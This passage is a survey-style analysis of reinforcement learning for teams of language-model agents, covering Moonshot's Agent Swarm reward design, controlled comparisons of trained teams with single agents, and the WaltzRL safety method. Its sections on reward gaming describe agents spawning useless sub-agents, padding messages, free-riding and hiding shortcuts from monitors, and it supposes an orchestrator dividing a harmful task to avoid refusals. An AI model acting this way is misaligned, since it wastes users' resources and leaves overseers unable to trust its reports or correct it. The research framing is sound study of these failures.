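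The reward still depends on the team's result, but only one agent learns from it, and that agent makes relatively few decisions. In one of Moonshot's tests, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100. If the orchestrator took all 15 and ten sub-agents took 50 each, training the whole team on a shared reward would mean assigning credit across 515 steps, while PARL assigns it only across the orchestrator's 15.

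The drawback is that the sub-agents cannot learn to cooperate better. The phone agent in the AppWorld trace withheld the username format, and a frozen phone agent would keep withholding it. A trained orchestrator could at best learn to ask for the format in its instructions.

### Two temporary bonuses

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish.

The main part, r_perf, scores the task's result. The second, r_parallel, is a bonus for creating sub-agents, and the third, r_finish, is a bonus for the share of sub-agents that complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero over training.

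The bonus for creating sub-agents is there to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator learns to do everything alone. In an invented example, the orchestrator succeeds 20% of the time alone, 10% of the time if it creates useless sub-agents, and 60% of the time if it divides the task well. A success earns 1, and creating sub-agents earns a bonus that starts at 0.3. Leaving out the finishing bonus for now, the average scores are:

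| Behaviour | Bonus of 0.3 | Bonus of 0.1 | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Creating useless sub-agents | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dividing the task well | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

At first, the orchestrator gets twice as much reward for creating useless sub-agents as for working alone, even though they halve the success rate. This is reward hacking, and it no longer gives a higher reward than working alone once the bonus falls below 0.1.

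Without the bonus, however, the orchestrator might never learn to divide the task. Suppose only one in 20 of its early divisions is good. Dividing then succeeds 12.5% of the time on average, which is worse than working alone, so training would discourage it. With the bonus, dividing scores 0.425 and the orchestrator keeps trying. PARL compares each attempt with the average of its group, so if every attempt in a group earns the same bonus, the bonus cancels out and only the task result separates good divisions from bad ones. In this example, once more than a fifth of the divisions are good, dividing beats working alone even without the bonus. If the bonus disappears before then, the orchestrator goes back to working alone.

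The bonus for finishing is meant to stop the orchestrator from creating many sub-agents without dividing the task meaningfully. It discourages subtasks that nobody can complete, but not trivial ones, which are easy to complete. If it adds another 0.2 when every sub-agent finishes, creating useless sub-agents with trivial subtasks would score 0.6 early in training. Removing both bonuses therefore protects better against this.

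Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for speed-up over working in sequence. But the Kimi Team defines it as a reward for creating sub-agents, whether or not they save time, which is why the orchestrator could exploit it.

### Counting only the slowest sub-agent

PARL also limits how long an attempt can take, using a measure called critical steps:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ).

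At each stage, the critical-step count adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to hand out three searches, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to combine the results. The team takes 54 steps in total, but only 32 are critical steps. Splitting the longest search into two searches of 15 steps each would reduce the critical steps to 17.

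The training tasks included broad searches, long documents and large batches of downloads, which are hard to finish in sequence within the limit. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to use sub-agents. Both accuracy and the number of sub-agents working at once rose during training.

Counting critical steps rewards a good division of work but does not penalise waste. In the example above, a fourth sub-agent could spend 20 steps on something pointless and the count would still be 32. If useless sub-agents also leave the success rate unchanged, the published reward gives the orchestrator no reason to stop creating them, even after the bonuses are gone. The user may pay for them, since Moonshot AI tells customers that a swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task.

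### Gains in accuracy and time

The Kimi Team compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. WideSearch tasks require collecting many facts, and the score balances how many of the required items an agent finds against how many of its items are correct. The third benchmark, Moonshot's own, includes tasks such as reading over 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words.

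| Benchmark | One agent | Swarm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| BrowseComp, with one agent allowed to clear its history | 74.9 | 78.4 | 3.5 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

The swarm's headline gain over a single agent on BrowseComp is 17.8 points, but it shrinks by 80%, to 3.5 points, when the single agent can clear its history. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the first comparison counted any task that exceeded the limit as a failure. Sub-agents avoid this problem because each keeps its own notes. Much of the swarm's advantage therefore seems to come from having room for more text, which a single agent can also get by discarding old text. The 3.5-point gain comes from a single run of the benchmark.

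The gain on Moonshot's own benchmark is also hard to generalise, because its designers chose tasks that reward working in parallel.

On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 times a baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. The technical report describes these as execution times, but Moonshot AI's launch post gives 3 to 4.5 as the factor by which critical steps fell, and says this reduced real time by a factor of up to 4.5. The post also reports an 80% cut in running time, or a fivefold speed-up, in internal tests, but doesn't identify the tasks.

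These results compare a swarm with a single agent, so they do not isolate the effect of training the orchestrator. That would require a second swarm with the same tools and an untrained orchestrator. The swarm could also use far more computation in total, and the technical report does not give the number of tokens used by the swarm or the single agent. When Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal budgets, teams did better on some tasks and worse on others.

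### What K2.6 and K3 changed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, released in April 2026, raises the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. The orchestrator can also detect when an agent fails or stalls and give its task to another. A preview feature called Claw Groups lets people and agents running on other companies' models join the team. Moonshot does not say whether or how it changed the swarm's training.

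On BrowseComp, the K2.6 swarm scored 86.3 and a single K2.6 agent that could clear its history scored 83.2, a gap of 3.1 points, close to the 3.5-point gap for K2.5. Moving from K2.5 to K2.6 improved a single agent's scores at least as much as using a swarm improved K2.5's. The single K2.6 agent beat the K2.5 swarm by 4.8 points on BrowseComp and 1.8 on WideSearch, although on WideSearch it could hide old tool results and the K2.5 agents could not.

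Agent Swarm now runs on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that can read a million tokens at once, about four times as many as K2.5. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a single K3 agent scores 90.4 on BrowseComp without trimming its history and 91.2 when it compresses older text, both higher than the K2.6 swarm's score. The model card gives no score for a K3 swarm, so how much the swarm still adds on this benchmark is unclear. A swarm may still save time, and K3's larger context window would not help one agent search 100 subjects at once.

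### The gap between company systems and academic experiments

The academic teams described so far trained models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, usually with two or three agents. MAGRPO's coding training run took 4.5 hours on one processor. Moonshot's training system can manage up to 100,000 agent tasks at once.

Zhang estimates that academic studies mostly evaluate runs of 10 to 100 steps, while Moonshot reports 1,500 to 4,000. Moonshot's figures are upper limits for its product, and the company has not published the length of a typical training run. The difference still matters for methods that give every step the same credit. A reward of 1 for success carries the same amount of information after 1,500 steps as after 15, but training has to identify which of many more decisions led to the success. Zhang warns that academic results may therefore overestimate how well methods for assigning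 credit would work in large commercial teams.

Large teams also make GRPO require much more compute, because it needs several attempts at every task. Eight attempts of 4,000 steps each would take 32,000 steps for one question. Eight attempts at the longest length in Zhang's typical range for academic runs would take 800 steps.

Companies publish too little for outsiders to close this gap. Moonshot discloses more than any other company Zhang examined. Its technical report gives the parts of the reward, the training objective and the name of the optimiser, and the model's weights are public. But the report leaves out the size of the two bonuses, how quickly they fell, how the program decided that a subtask was complete, and how many tasks the orchestrator trained on. It also includes no experiment that removes either bonus, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bonuses were necessary.

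Even this much detail is unusual. Anthropic has described how 16 parallel copies of Claude built a C compiler of about 100,000 lines over roughly 2,000 sessions. As Zhang points out, that account shows how a large team can work, but not whether anyone trained the agents to coordinate.

None of the 84 works in Zhang's survey explicitly trains a team to decide when to stop, a gap that appears in both academic and company work. Teams instead stop when an outside check accepts the answer or they reach a fixed limit. Not knowing when to stop was one of the most frequent failures in the MAST traces. One way to train this decision would be to subtract a small amount from the reward for each further step, though too large a deduction would teach the team to give up early.

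### How trained teams game their rewards

Useless sub-agents are one of several ways a team can raise its reward without doing better work. Zhang describes others, along with possible protections:

| Behaviour | Why it pays | Possible protection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless parallel work | The reward includes a bonus for creating sub-agents | Remove the bonus as training goes on | The Kimi Team describes it but gives no rate |
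| Padded messages | A judge gives partial credit for each message | Reward the outcome of a debate, not its length | Zhang reports it in debates, without figures |
| Needless tool calls | Each successful call earns something | Make the payment depend on the task result | Zhang reports it, without figures |
| A judge that drifts with the agents | The judge and the agents share the same weaknesses | Tie the judge to an outside check, such as a proof checker | Zhang argues for it, without figures |

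Zhang also lists free-riding and writes that published work has directly measured at least two of these five behaviours, but doesn't name the two. Free-riding is clearly one, since the ReMA experiments measured it. The survey explains why the reward would encourage each of the four behaviours in the table, but not how often they happen.

SHARP also rewards valid tool calls, but training hardly changed the share of worker calls that made no measurable difference. Those calls were wasteful but are not evidence of reward hacking.

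The protections are only partial. Suppose each successful tool call adds a bonus of 0.02 to the reward. Giving the bonus only when the task succeeds removes the incentive to make needless calls in attempts that are bound to fail. But in a successful attempt, 20 needless calls would still raise the reward from 1 to 1.4. Capping the total bonus or penalizing each call would address this more directly.

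A drifting judge is harder to detect because the scores keep rising. If a reviewer and its judge share a blind spot, training teaches the reviewer to write reviews the judge scores highly, and training the judge further on those reviews can reinforce the blind spot. Zhang cites CriticLean, which trains its critic using a program that checks formal proofs, as a way to base the judge on something other than another model's assessments.

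Moonshot's Kimi Team scores K2.5 with fixed rules on tasks that have a checkable answer. For general tasks, it uses language models as judges and varies their scoring guides to reduce reward hacking. The technical report does not measure how well varying the guides works.

Adding terms to a reward gives agents more to learn from but also more to exploit. Zhang notes that reported gains tend to be smaller for methods with many reward terms than for simpler ones. The studies used different tasks and baselines, so Zhang treats the link as a hypothesis.

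The swarm's published reward has no safety term, and its three benchmarks measure task success and speed, not harm. Freezing the sub-agents prevents the swarm's training from weakening their tendency to refuse harmful requests. But an orchestrator rewarded only for results could still learn to word or divide a harmful task so that no sub-agent recognizes a reason to refuse.

### Penalising what a model writes

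A finding about a single model suggests that penalising a team's agents for messages that mention bad behaviour could teach them to hide it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

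The same could happen to messages between agents. Suppose the coder in the spreadsheet project tells the tester that it copied real customer orders into the test folder, and a monitor lowers the team's reward. The team can avoid the penalty by using invented orders or by leaving out the warning. Leaving it out takes less work, but then the tester won't know to keep the folder private.

Google's finding does not show that teams would respond this way, because it concerns one model's reasoning, which no teammate depended on. Teammates use each other's messages, so hiding information can make the task fail and lower a joint reward. That would discourage silence about a username format, but not about customer data, because the button works whether or not an agent mentions the data. The finding also concerns a penalty, so it is not direct evidence about rewarding agents for helpful or honest messages.

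Developers could test this by training one team with a penalty on messages and another with a penalty on harmful actions, such as copying from the order database. They would need to count both teams' harmful actions from the record of tool calls, because counting from messages would make a team that had learned to stay silent look safer.

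## Does training the team beat training one agent?

A trained team can beat a trained single agent because its agents have learned to work together, or because the arrangement lets the model make more attempts and write more. Most comparisons don't separate these effects. In *MAS-OPD*, for example, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B both alone and in a team of two agents that answer separately and then revise if they disagree. Over six coding and mathematics benchmarks, the trained team averaged 6.8 points more than the trained single agent, but the untrained team was already 4.2 points ahead of that same agent. With the 4B model, the trained team led by 7.4 points and the untrained team by 2.2.

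The rest of the team's lead could still have little to do with teamwork, because a model trained alone might also do better in the team's arrangement. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng et al., 2026) tests this with a control that puts a model trained alone into that arrangement. The paper's first version, from May 2026, reported that trained teams usually matched or beat a single trained agent. A later version makes the control central and reaches a conclusion less favourable to team training.

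### Thirty-six training runs

The study covers three workflows. In the first, a generator answers a question and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back with criticism. The generator gets up to three attempts at a mathematics problem and two at a coding problem. In the second, three voters answer separately and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers. In the third, an orchestrator makes a plan, up to three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer produces the final answer.

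Zeng and colleagues trained each of the three workflows separately on mathematics and code, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each combination once with a shared policy and once with separate policies, for a total of 36 runs. With a shared policy, every role updates the same adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen model. With separate policies, each role has its own adapter, except that the three voters share one and the three workers share another.

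Every run used GRPO with a joint reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The training program calculated advantages separately for each role, as Dr. MAS does, so a baseline shared across roles cannot have caused the failures in these runs.

### The same model in every role

For the key control, Zeng and colleagues put a model trained alone in every role of the same workflow, without further training. If the team trained together does no better than these copies, training together has added no measurable benefit.

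On mathematics at 1.7B, the base model answered 25.9% of problems correctly, and single-agent RL raised this to 49.9%. The teams compare as follows:

| Workflow | Model trained alone, in every role | Trained team, separate policies | Trained team, shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 48.4 | 57.6 | 50.5 |
| Voting | 50.2 | 50.9 | 46.5 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 58.5 | 55.5 | 52.3 |

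Every workflow improved on its untrained version. Training the generator and evaluator together seems clearly better than single-agent RL. The orchestrator's team also did moderately better than single-agent RL, but the control shows that this gain can't be credited to team training. A model that had never trained in a team scored 58.5% in the orchestrator's workflow, 3 points more than the team trained for it and about the same as the best trained team in the table.

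The pattern holds across the grid. If gaps of under two points, and gaps that fail a significance test, count as ties, the trained team beat the control in five of the 36 runs, tied in 11 and lost in 20. All five wins went to the generator and evaluator with separate policies. Their lead over the control, in percentage points, was:

| Task | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.7 | +9.1 | +3.3 |
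| Code | +4.0 | +3.1 | −9.0 |

On coding problems, the trained pair of 4B models passed 30.3%. The model trained alone passed 33.3% with a single answer and 39.3% when it played both roles. Part of this gap may come from the pair's short training run, which stopped at step 160. The matching pair with a shared policy reached its best score, 38.1%, at step 230, but that was still below what the model trained alone scored when it played both roles.

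### What the winning pair learned

Zeng and colleagues limited each mathematics answer to 5,120 tokens, and the winning pair learned to work around the limit. The 1.7B generator reached the limit on 3% of first attempts before training and on 58% at the pair's best checkpoint. The evaluator sent nearly all of these unfinished attempts back, and the generator continued them in its next turn.

Of the 1,412 test problems, the generator's first attempt solved 537, or 38%, well below the 49.9% of the model trained alone. The pair then solved 293 of the 808 problems where the first attempt was cut off and wrong, but none of the 67 where it was finished but wrong. That brought the total to 830 correct answers, or 58.8% (the 57.6% came from a separate evaluation).

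So the evaluator had learned to recognise unfinished answers but rarely caught wrong ones. At the last checkpoint examined, it accepted all 550 finished correct answers and rejected only 2 of 99 finished wrong ones. The joint reward gave neither agent much incentive to change. The generator loses no reward by writing long answers if the evaluator reliably gives it another turn, and the evaluator gets full reward for giving it one.

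This is real coordination, because each agent's behaviour helps only when combined with the other's. A model trained alone had not learned this behaviour, so it scored slightly lower as a pair than by itself. But ordinary software can also detect an unfinished answer. Zeng and colleagues gave the model trained alone a fixed rule, with no evaluator, that let it continue whenever the limit cut it off. They also tried doubling the limit and taking a vote over three separate answers.

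| Mathematics | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Tokens per problem at 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone, one answer | 31.4 | 49.9 | 66.6 | 3,300 |
| Trained alone, continues if cut off | 33.3 | 55.9 | 73.3 | 4,100 |
| Trained alone, one answer of up to 10,240 tokens | 33.8 | 57.4 | 74.6 | 4,000 |
| Trained alone, vote over three answers | 36.9 | 57.8 | 74.0 | 10,000 |
| Trained generator and evaluator | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 | 7,500 |

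At the two larger model sizes, the fixed rule recovers 78% of the pair's lead over a single answer, and a single answer with the longer limit recovers more than 90%. The longer answer uses about half as many tokens as the pair. With the 1.7B model, replacing the trained evaluator with the fixed rule raised the trained generator's score from 57.6% to 60.4%, though that difference could be chance.

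The 0.6B pair is harder to replace. The fixed rule recovers less than a quarter of its lead, and the pair still beats the vote over three answers by 2.6 points. But the two agents had partly stopped dividing the work, because the evaluator had begun solving problems itself. In 344 of the 408 problems the pair solved after a wrong first attempt, the evaluator wrote the correct answer before the generator did.

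*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gives a similar warning about extra computation. It used an automatic search to improve a team and a single agent without changing the model's weights. Both solved 73.9% of tasks when the team could use two to three times as much computation.

### Wrong voters with full marks

The voting team shows how a joint reward can hold back the agents that do most of the problem-solving. Suppose two voters are right, one is wrong and the aggregator picks the right answer. All three voters receive a reward of 1, so training reinforces the wrong answer too. About a quarter of the voters' rewarded answers on mathematics were wrong, averaged over the checkpoints Zeng and colleagues examined. Voters were on average 9.7 points less accurate than a model trained alone for a similar number of steps.

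Rewarding each 1.7B voter for its own answer, and only the aggregator for the final one, raised the team's best score from 50.9% to 56.0%. Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, found that local rewards did the most damage to their writing team. The results probably differ because a voter's answer is a complete solution that a program can grade in isolation, whereas a section of a report has to fit the sections around it.

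The trained aggregator did only slightly better than a plurality vote. At the last checkpoint examined, it beat the vote by 0.5 points at 1.7B parameters and 3.1 points at 4B.

### Why a shared policy learns slowly

Most teams learned faster and reached a higher peak with separate policies than with a shared one. The shared policy was at a disadvantage on mathematics because the training formula averages the loss over the tokens of each output before combining the outputs. A short output therefore counts as much as a long one, and each of its tokens counts for more.

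In the 1.7B voting team, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average and each voter wrote 2,241, so each aggregator token counted nearly 14 times as much as a voter token in training. The aggregator made one call in four but accounted for 76% to 90% of the gradient on the shared weights. Most of each update trained the model to choose between answers, and the model was slow to learn to solve problems.

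Zeng and colleagues tested this by weighting each role's loss by the average length of its outputs. With this weighting, the team made most of its gain in 136 training steps, compared with 281 without it and 109 with separate policies. The imbalance largely disappeared on code, where the aggregator's and voters' outputs were about equally long.

Anyone who trains a whole team on one set of weights is choosing how much each role matters, often without noticing. Training a single agent doesn't involve this choice.

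### Why separate policies can decline

Training separate policies, the faster arrangement, can lose accuracy as training continues. On mathematics, the 1.7B voting team with separate policies peaked at 50.9% after 190 steps and fell to 40.7% by step 300. The 4B team fell from 68.1% to 54.9%. The orchestrator teams of both sizes also declined, as did the 1.7B generator-evaluator team late in its run.

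In the voting and orchestrator teams, the problem came from the role that has three copies. The three voters share one adapter, and the training program updated it once for each voter's batch of answers. This meant three updates per training step, compared with one for the aggregator's adapter. Over time, the voters' weights drifted steadily in one direction, their word choice became much more random, and more of their answers hit the length limit.

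Several further runs with the 1.7B voting team narrowed down the cause:

| Version | Best score | Change by the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 50.9 | −10.2 |
| Separate policies, local reward for each voter | 56.0 | −8.3 |
| One solver with the same three updates, no team | 50.2 | −7.4 |
| Shared policy, weighted by length | 49.2 | −14.5 |
| Separate policies, voters' updates merged into one | 60.9 | −2.0 |

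A single solver that took three updates per step also declined, so the collapse requires neither a team nor a joint reward. The weighted shared policy matched the speed of separate policies but then lost even more of its accuracy.

In the last row, where updates were merged, the voting team kept improving until step 470 and reached 60.9%. Single-agent RL peaked at 53.9% in a run of 430 steps. Voting over three answers from the model trained alone gave 57.8%, though that model had trained for only 290 steps. The voting team's failure to beat the control in the main grid may therefore be partly due to an optimiser setting, and a longer comparison with merged updates could turn out differently.

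### How far the result reaches

Zeng and colleagues ran each setting once. Zhong and colleagues repeated every training run five times, and their 1.7B team's scores had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.7 points on the four benchmarks other than the small AIME exams. A 3-point gap between two single runs could therefore be luck, and two of the winning pair's five victories are about that size. Zeng and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint on the same problems they used to score it. When they corrected for this, the pair led the strongest alternative by 3.2 points at 0.6B and 2.1 at 1.7B, but trailed it by 1.1 at 4B.

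The models are small and all come from one family. More importantly, a single model can attempt every problem in the grid alone, with all the information available and no tools. Teams have less to offer there than on tasks where each agent sees only part of the information, as in CooperBench, or where the roles differ more sharply, as in AT-GRPO's planning tasks. The study is good evidence that single-agent RL in the same workflow should be the first baseline for a trained team. It leaves open whether team training matters more when the agents depend on each other.

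### When a team should need fewer examples

In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu (2026) analyze mathematically how many training examples a learner needs before it is very likely to score within ε of the best its kind of policy can reach. The answer depends on whether the parts of a task can be judged separately.

Let d be the number of trainable parameters in a single agent and dᵢ the number in agent i of a team of K. Leaving out logarithmic terms, the number of examples grows in proportion to:

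| Learner | Examples needed, at most |
|---|---|
| Single agent | d / ε² |
| Team with independent subtasks | max dᵢ / ε² |
| Team with dependent subtasks | K² Σ dᵢ / ε² |

Suppose three agents each have a third as many parameters as the single agent. If their subtasks are independent, the team needs about a third as many training examples, because the number needed depends only on the hardest subtask. If each subtask depends on the ones before it, the bound on the number of examples is nine times the single agent's. This factor is the number of agents squared, and it reflects early mistakes that carry through to later agents. To keep an advantage under this bound, the three agents together could have only a ninth of the single agent's parameters.

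Developers can also force a dependent task into independent parts and accept a reward that is slightly wrong. If the false reward differs from the true one by at most α, the number of examples rises by a factor of about

1 / (1 − 2α/ε)².

For a target of ε = 0.1 and an error of α = 0.02, the factor is 1 / 0.6² = 2.8. The three equal agents would then need about 93% as many examples as the single agent, so they lose almost all of their threefold advantage. If α reaches 0.05, the guarantee fails however many examples there are.

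Su and Wu tested the predictions on artificial data and on school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The team learned faster than the single agent when the task was a series of unrelated questions, but slower when one team member had to do the thinking and the next had to do the solving. The gap widened on both kinds of task as the number of agents grew.

The theory favours teams when each agent's part can be scored without looking at the others. Teams need a joint reward least in this case, because a local reward for each agent is enough. The work of the website team's planner, coder and tester can't be scored separately in this way.

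Su and Wu's result also seems to conflict with that of Zeng and colleagues, whose only winning team was one in which each agent depended heavily on the other, but both can be right. By the formula, two dependent agents, each with an adapter as large as the single agent's, could need up to 2² × 2 = 8 times as many examples. The formulas give upper limits, so a team with a high limit does not necessarily learn slowly. They also measure the distance to the best score each arrangement can reach, and the pair's best score was higher because a second turn gave it more room to write. In Su and Wu's model, each agent writes its part once and no agent sends anything back.

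### New kinds of task

A team that has learned to work together on one kind of task may not do so on another. Jang and Kim (2026) tested this in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* using adaptive teams, which learn which roles to use and which agents should talk to each other. The model's weights stay fixed, so the study concerns learned team structures rather than reinforcement learning of the agents.

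Using the open model GPT-oss-20B, So and colleagues adapted teams to one kind of question with 60 examples and tried them on five other kinds. One of the two methods they tested, AgentDropout, starts with a densely connected team and removes the links that contribute least. The table gives the accuracy of some of these teams, in per cent.

| Team adapted to | Legal | Detective | Several documents | Science | Mathematics | True or false |
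|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of question tested | 63.5 | 47.9 | 58.4 | 38.9 | 63.8 | 72.5 |
| Legal questions | 63.5 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| True-or-false questions | 0.6 | 0.5 | 41.5 | 0.1 | 15.7 | 72.5 |
| A mixture of all six | 60.2 | 46.7 | 52.9 | 41.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |

So and colleagues call the losses "topological overfitting", meaning that the team's structure fits its training task too closely. Their example is the legal team, which scored 63.5% on legal questions and averaged 55.8% on the other five kinds, but that gap mostly reflects how hard the tests are. Teams adapted to those five kinds averaged only 56.3% on them, so the legal team lost about half a point.

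The team adapted to true-or-false questions failed far more seriously, because its agents kept answering "true" when the question required a number or a choice from a list. Training on a mixture largely prevented this with GPT-oss-20B. With a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the team trained on the mixture scored 70.0% on legal questions but only 7.0% on mathematics.

Their other finding is "illusory coordination", in which a team gets the answers right while its agents ignore their roles or one another. They measure how well agent i keeps to its role as

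Rᵢ = S₁ × (1 − S₂),

where S₁ is the similarity in meaning between its role description and its output, and S₂ is the average similarity between its output and its teammates'. On science questions, the legal team beat the team adapted to science, yet its role score was only 22% of what it had been on legal questions. Some agents had roles that no longer made sense, such as an extractor of legal text that did physics calculations.

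The measure is rough, because a reviewer who rightly confirms a colleague's answer will write something similar and score lower for it. Swapping parts of the teams gives more direct evidence. When So and colleagues replaced a team's links with those learned on another kind of question, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, while replacing its roles lowered accuracy by 13.0 points. The roles clearly mattered, but who talked to whom made little difference except on questions that combine several documents, where replacing the links reduced accuracy by 5.4 points.

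Results on transfer are more encouraging in studies that do train the model's weights, and one of these studies conflicts with the control result from Zeng and colleagues. *Compositional RL* (2026) took models trained on one set of problems and tested them in a team on olympiad problems they had not trained for. Models trained for their own correctness scored 20 to 25 points below the untrained model, while a model trained for collaboration scored 7.5 points above it. Zeng and colleagues tested their models on the kind of problem the models had trained on. A model trained alone may therefore work well in a team on familiar problems but poorly on problems too hard for it to solve by itself.

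*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) also found that team training raised average scores on all seven collaboration tasks that the models had not trained on, including one that requires agents to combine facts from different paragraphs. The method gives rewards for individual statements and requests that a program can check. With Qwen3-8B, it led to higher scores on all seven tasks than rewarding only the team's result, and it did so on six of the seven with each of the other models.

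Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* that agents trained together often fail when paired with an unfamiliar partner. They blame this partly on free-riding during training, since an agent that has learned to rely on one capable partner has little to contribute when paired with another. Making agents more cautious about relying on a partner's behaviour led to more reliable cooperation with new partners, including on a task with language models.

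## Two agents trained together to give safe and useful answers

The trained teams described so far earned rewards mainly for completing tasks. Qiu and colleagues added a safety penalty but did not measure its effect. WaltzRL, a method from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, makes safety the goal of training and measures it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *The Alignment Waltz*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. WaltzRL trains two language models as a pair. One answers the user, and the other judges the answer and suggests how to improve it.

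The pair has to avoid two opposite mistakes: unsafe answers, which contain harmful content, and overrefusals, which turn down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model overrefuses when it declines to explain how to steal someone's heart.

### Why a filter makes overrefusal worse

Many developers add a filter, a separate model that checks each answer and replaces it with a refusal if it detects anything unsafe. Because the filter can only add refusals, the number of overrefusals can only stay the same or rise. The filter also discards a long, useful answer because of one risky passage.

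Zhang and colleagues tested Meta's filter, Llama Guard 4, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The filter cut unsafe answers from an average of 26.5% to 9.0% but raised overrefusals from 25.7% to 29.8%. They then trained the same model for safety with reinforcement learning. Adding the filter to the trained model cut unsafe answers from 12.2% to 5.3% but raised overrefusals from 8.6% to 14.9%.

The filter blocked more of the trained model's answers to harmless requests than the original model's, partly because the trained model answered more of these requests (91.4% versus 74.3%). The filter also blocked a larger share of the trained model's answers, about 6.9% compared with 5.5%.

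### How the pair works

Both agents start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different instructions. They handle a request like this:

1. The answering agent writes a first answer.
2. The adviser reasons about it privately, marks it as unsafe, overrefusing or neither, and writes advice.
3. If the adviser marked it as neither, the user gets the first answer.
4. Otherwise, the answering agent reads the advice, but not the reasoning or the marks, and writes a new answer for the user.

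In one example, the answering agent refused to answer a question about legitimate ways to disguise a source of income. The adviser marked this as an overrefusal and suggested a general discussion of blind trusts and offshore accounts. The answering agent then wrote that discussion.

The adviser is still used after training, so an attacker has to get past both agents. The added protection depends on how different the two have become, since copies of one model may miss the same attacks.

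### The two rewards

The answering agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer is neither unsafe nor an overrefusal, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that refused everything would receive 0 on the harmless requests.

The adviser's reward depends on the change its advice brings, which is the revised answer's reward minus the first answer's:

| First answer | Revised answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or overrefusing | Good | +1 |
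| Unsafe or overrefusing | Still unsafe or overrefusing | 0 |
| Good | Still good | 0 |
| Good | Unsafe or overrefusing | −1 |

The full formula is

R = 0.65 × D × L + 0.25 × L + 0.1 × F,

where D is the change, L is 1 if the adviser judged the first answer correctly and 0 if not, and F is 1 if its output has the right format.

Suppose the answering agent refuses a harmless request. If the adviser marks this as an overrefusal and its advice leads to a good answer, the adviser receives a reward of 0.65 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.0. If its judgement is right but the answering agent refuses again, the adviser receives 0.35. If the adviser wrongly marks the refusal as unsafe, it receives only 0.1, even if its advice works.

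The improvement earns a reward only when the adviser's judgement is correct, because that judgement decides whether the answering agent sees any advice. When Zhang and colleagues removed this condition, the advice was still useful, but the adviser's judgements became less accurate during training because the reward for improvement outweighed the incentive to judge well.

The condition also cancels the −1 for harmful advice. Advice can spoil an answer only if the answer was good, and an adviser that correctly judges an answer to be good gives no advice. Harmful advice therefore always comes with a wrong judgement, so the formula multiplies the −1 by zero. The adviser misses only the 0.25 it would have earned for a correct judgement.

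WaltzRL gives each agent its own reward, so it has no joint reward in the strict sense. The adviser's reward is closer to leave-one-out credit, because it compares the result with and without the advice. An adviser can't free-ride on a partner that already answers well, because the difference is then zero.

### Why training has two stages

In the first stage, the answering agent stays frozen while the adviser learns to judge answers and use the right format. In the second, both agents learn at once, and the adviser no longer receives the separate reward of 0.25 for correct judgements. Each stage uses 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse.

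The stages are separate because the adviser has little to practise on once the answering agent improves and most of its first answers need no advice. If 90% of first answers are good, an adviser that approves everything receives an average of 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 from the judgement term without assessing any answers. Zhang and colleagues dropped the term to prevent the adviser from overfitting to such lopsided data.

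Dropping it also removes the only penalty for unneeded advice. In the second stage, the adviser earns 0.1 whether it leaves a good answer alone or spoils it, and 0.75 for repairing a bad one, so an adviser in doubt does best to intervene. The results fit this incentive. After both stages, the adviser intervened on 43.1% of the harmless prompts in the OR-Bench test set, compared with 29.9% after the first stage alone, even though first answers had improved in the meantime.

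The second stage still cut overrefusals on OR-Bench from 35.1% to 9.9%, and unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, from 11.7% to 4.6%.

### Results against each baseline

The tests used three sets of harmful prompts (WildJailbreak, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT) and two sets of harmless ones (OR-Bench and a harmless part of FORTRESS). All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

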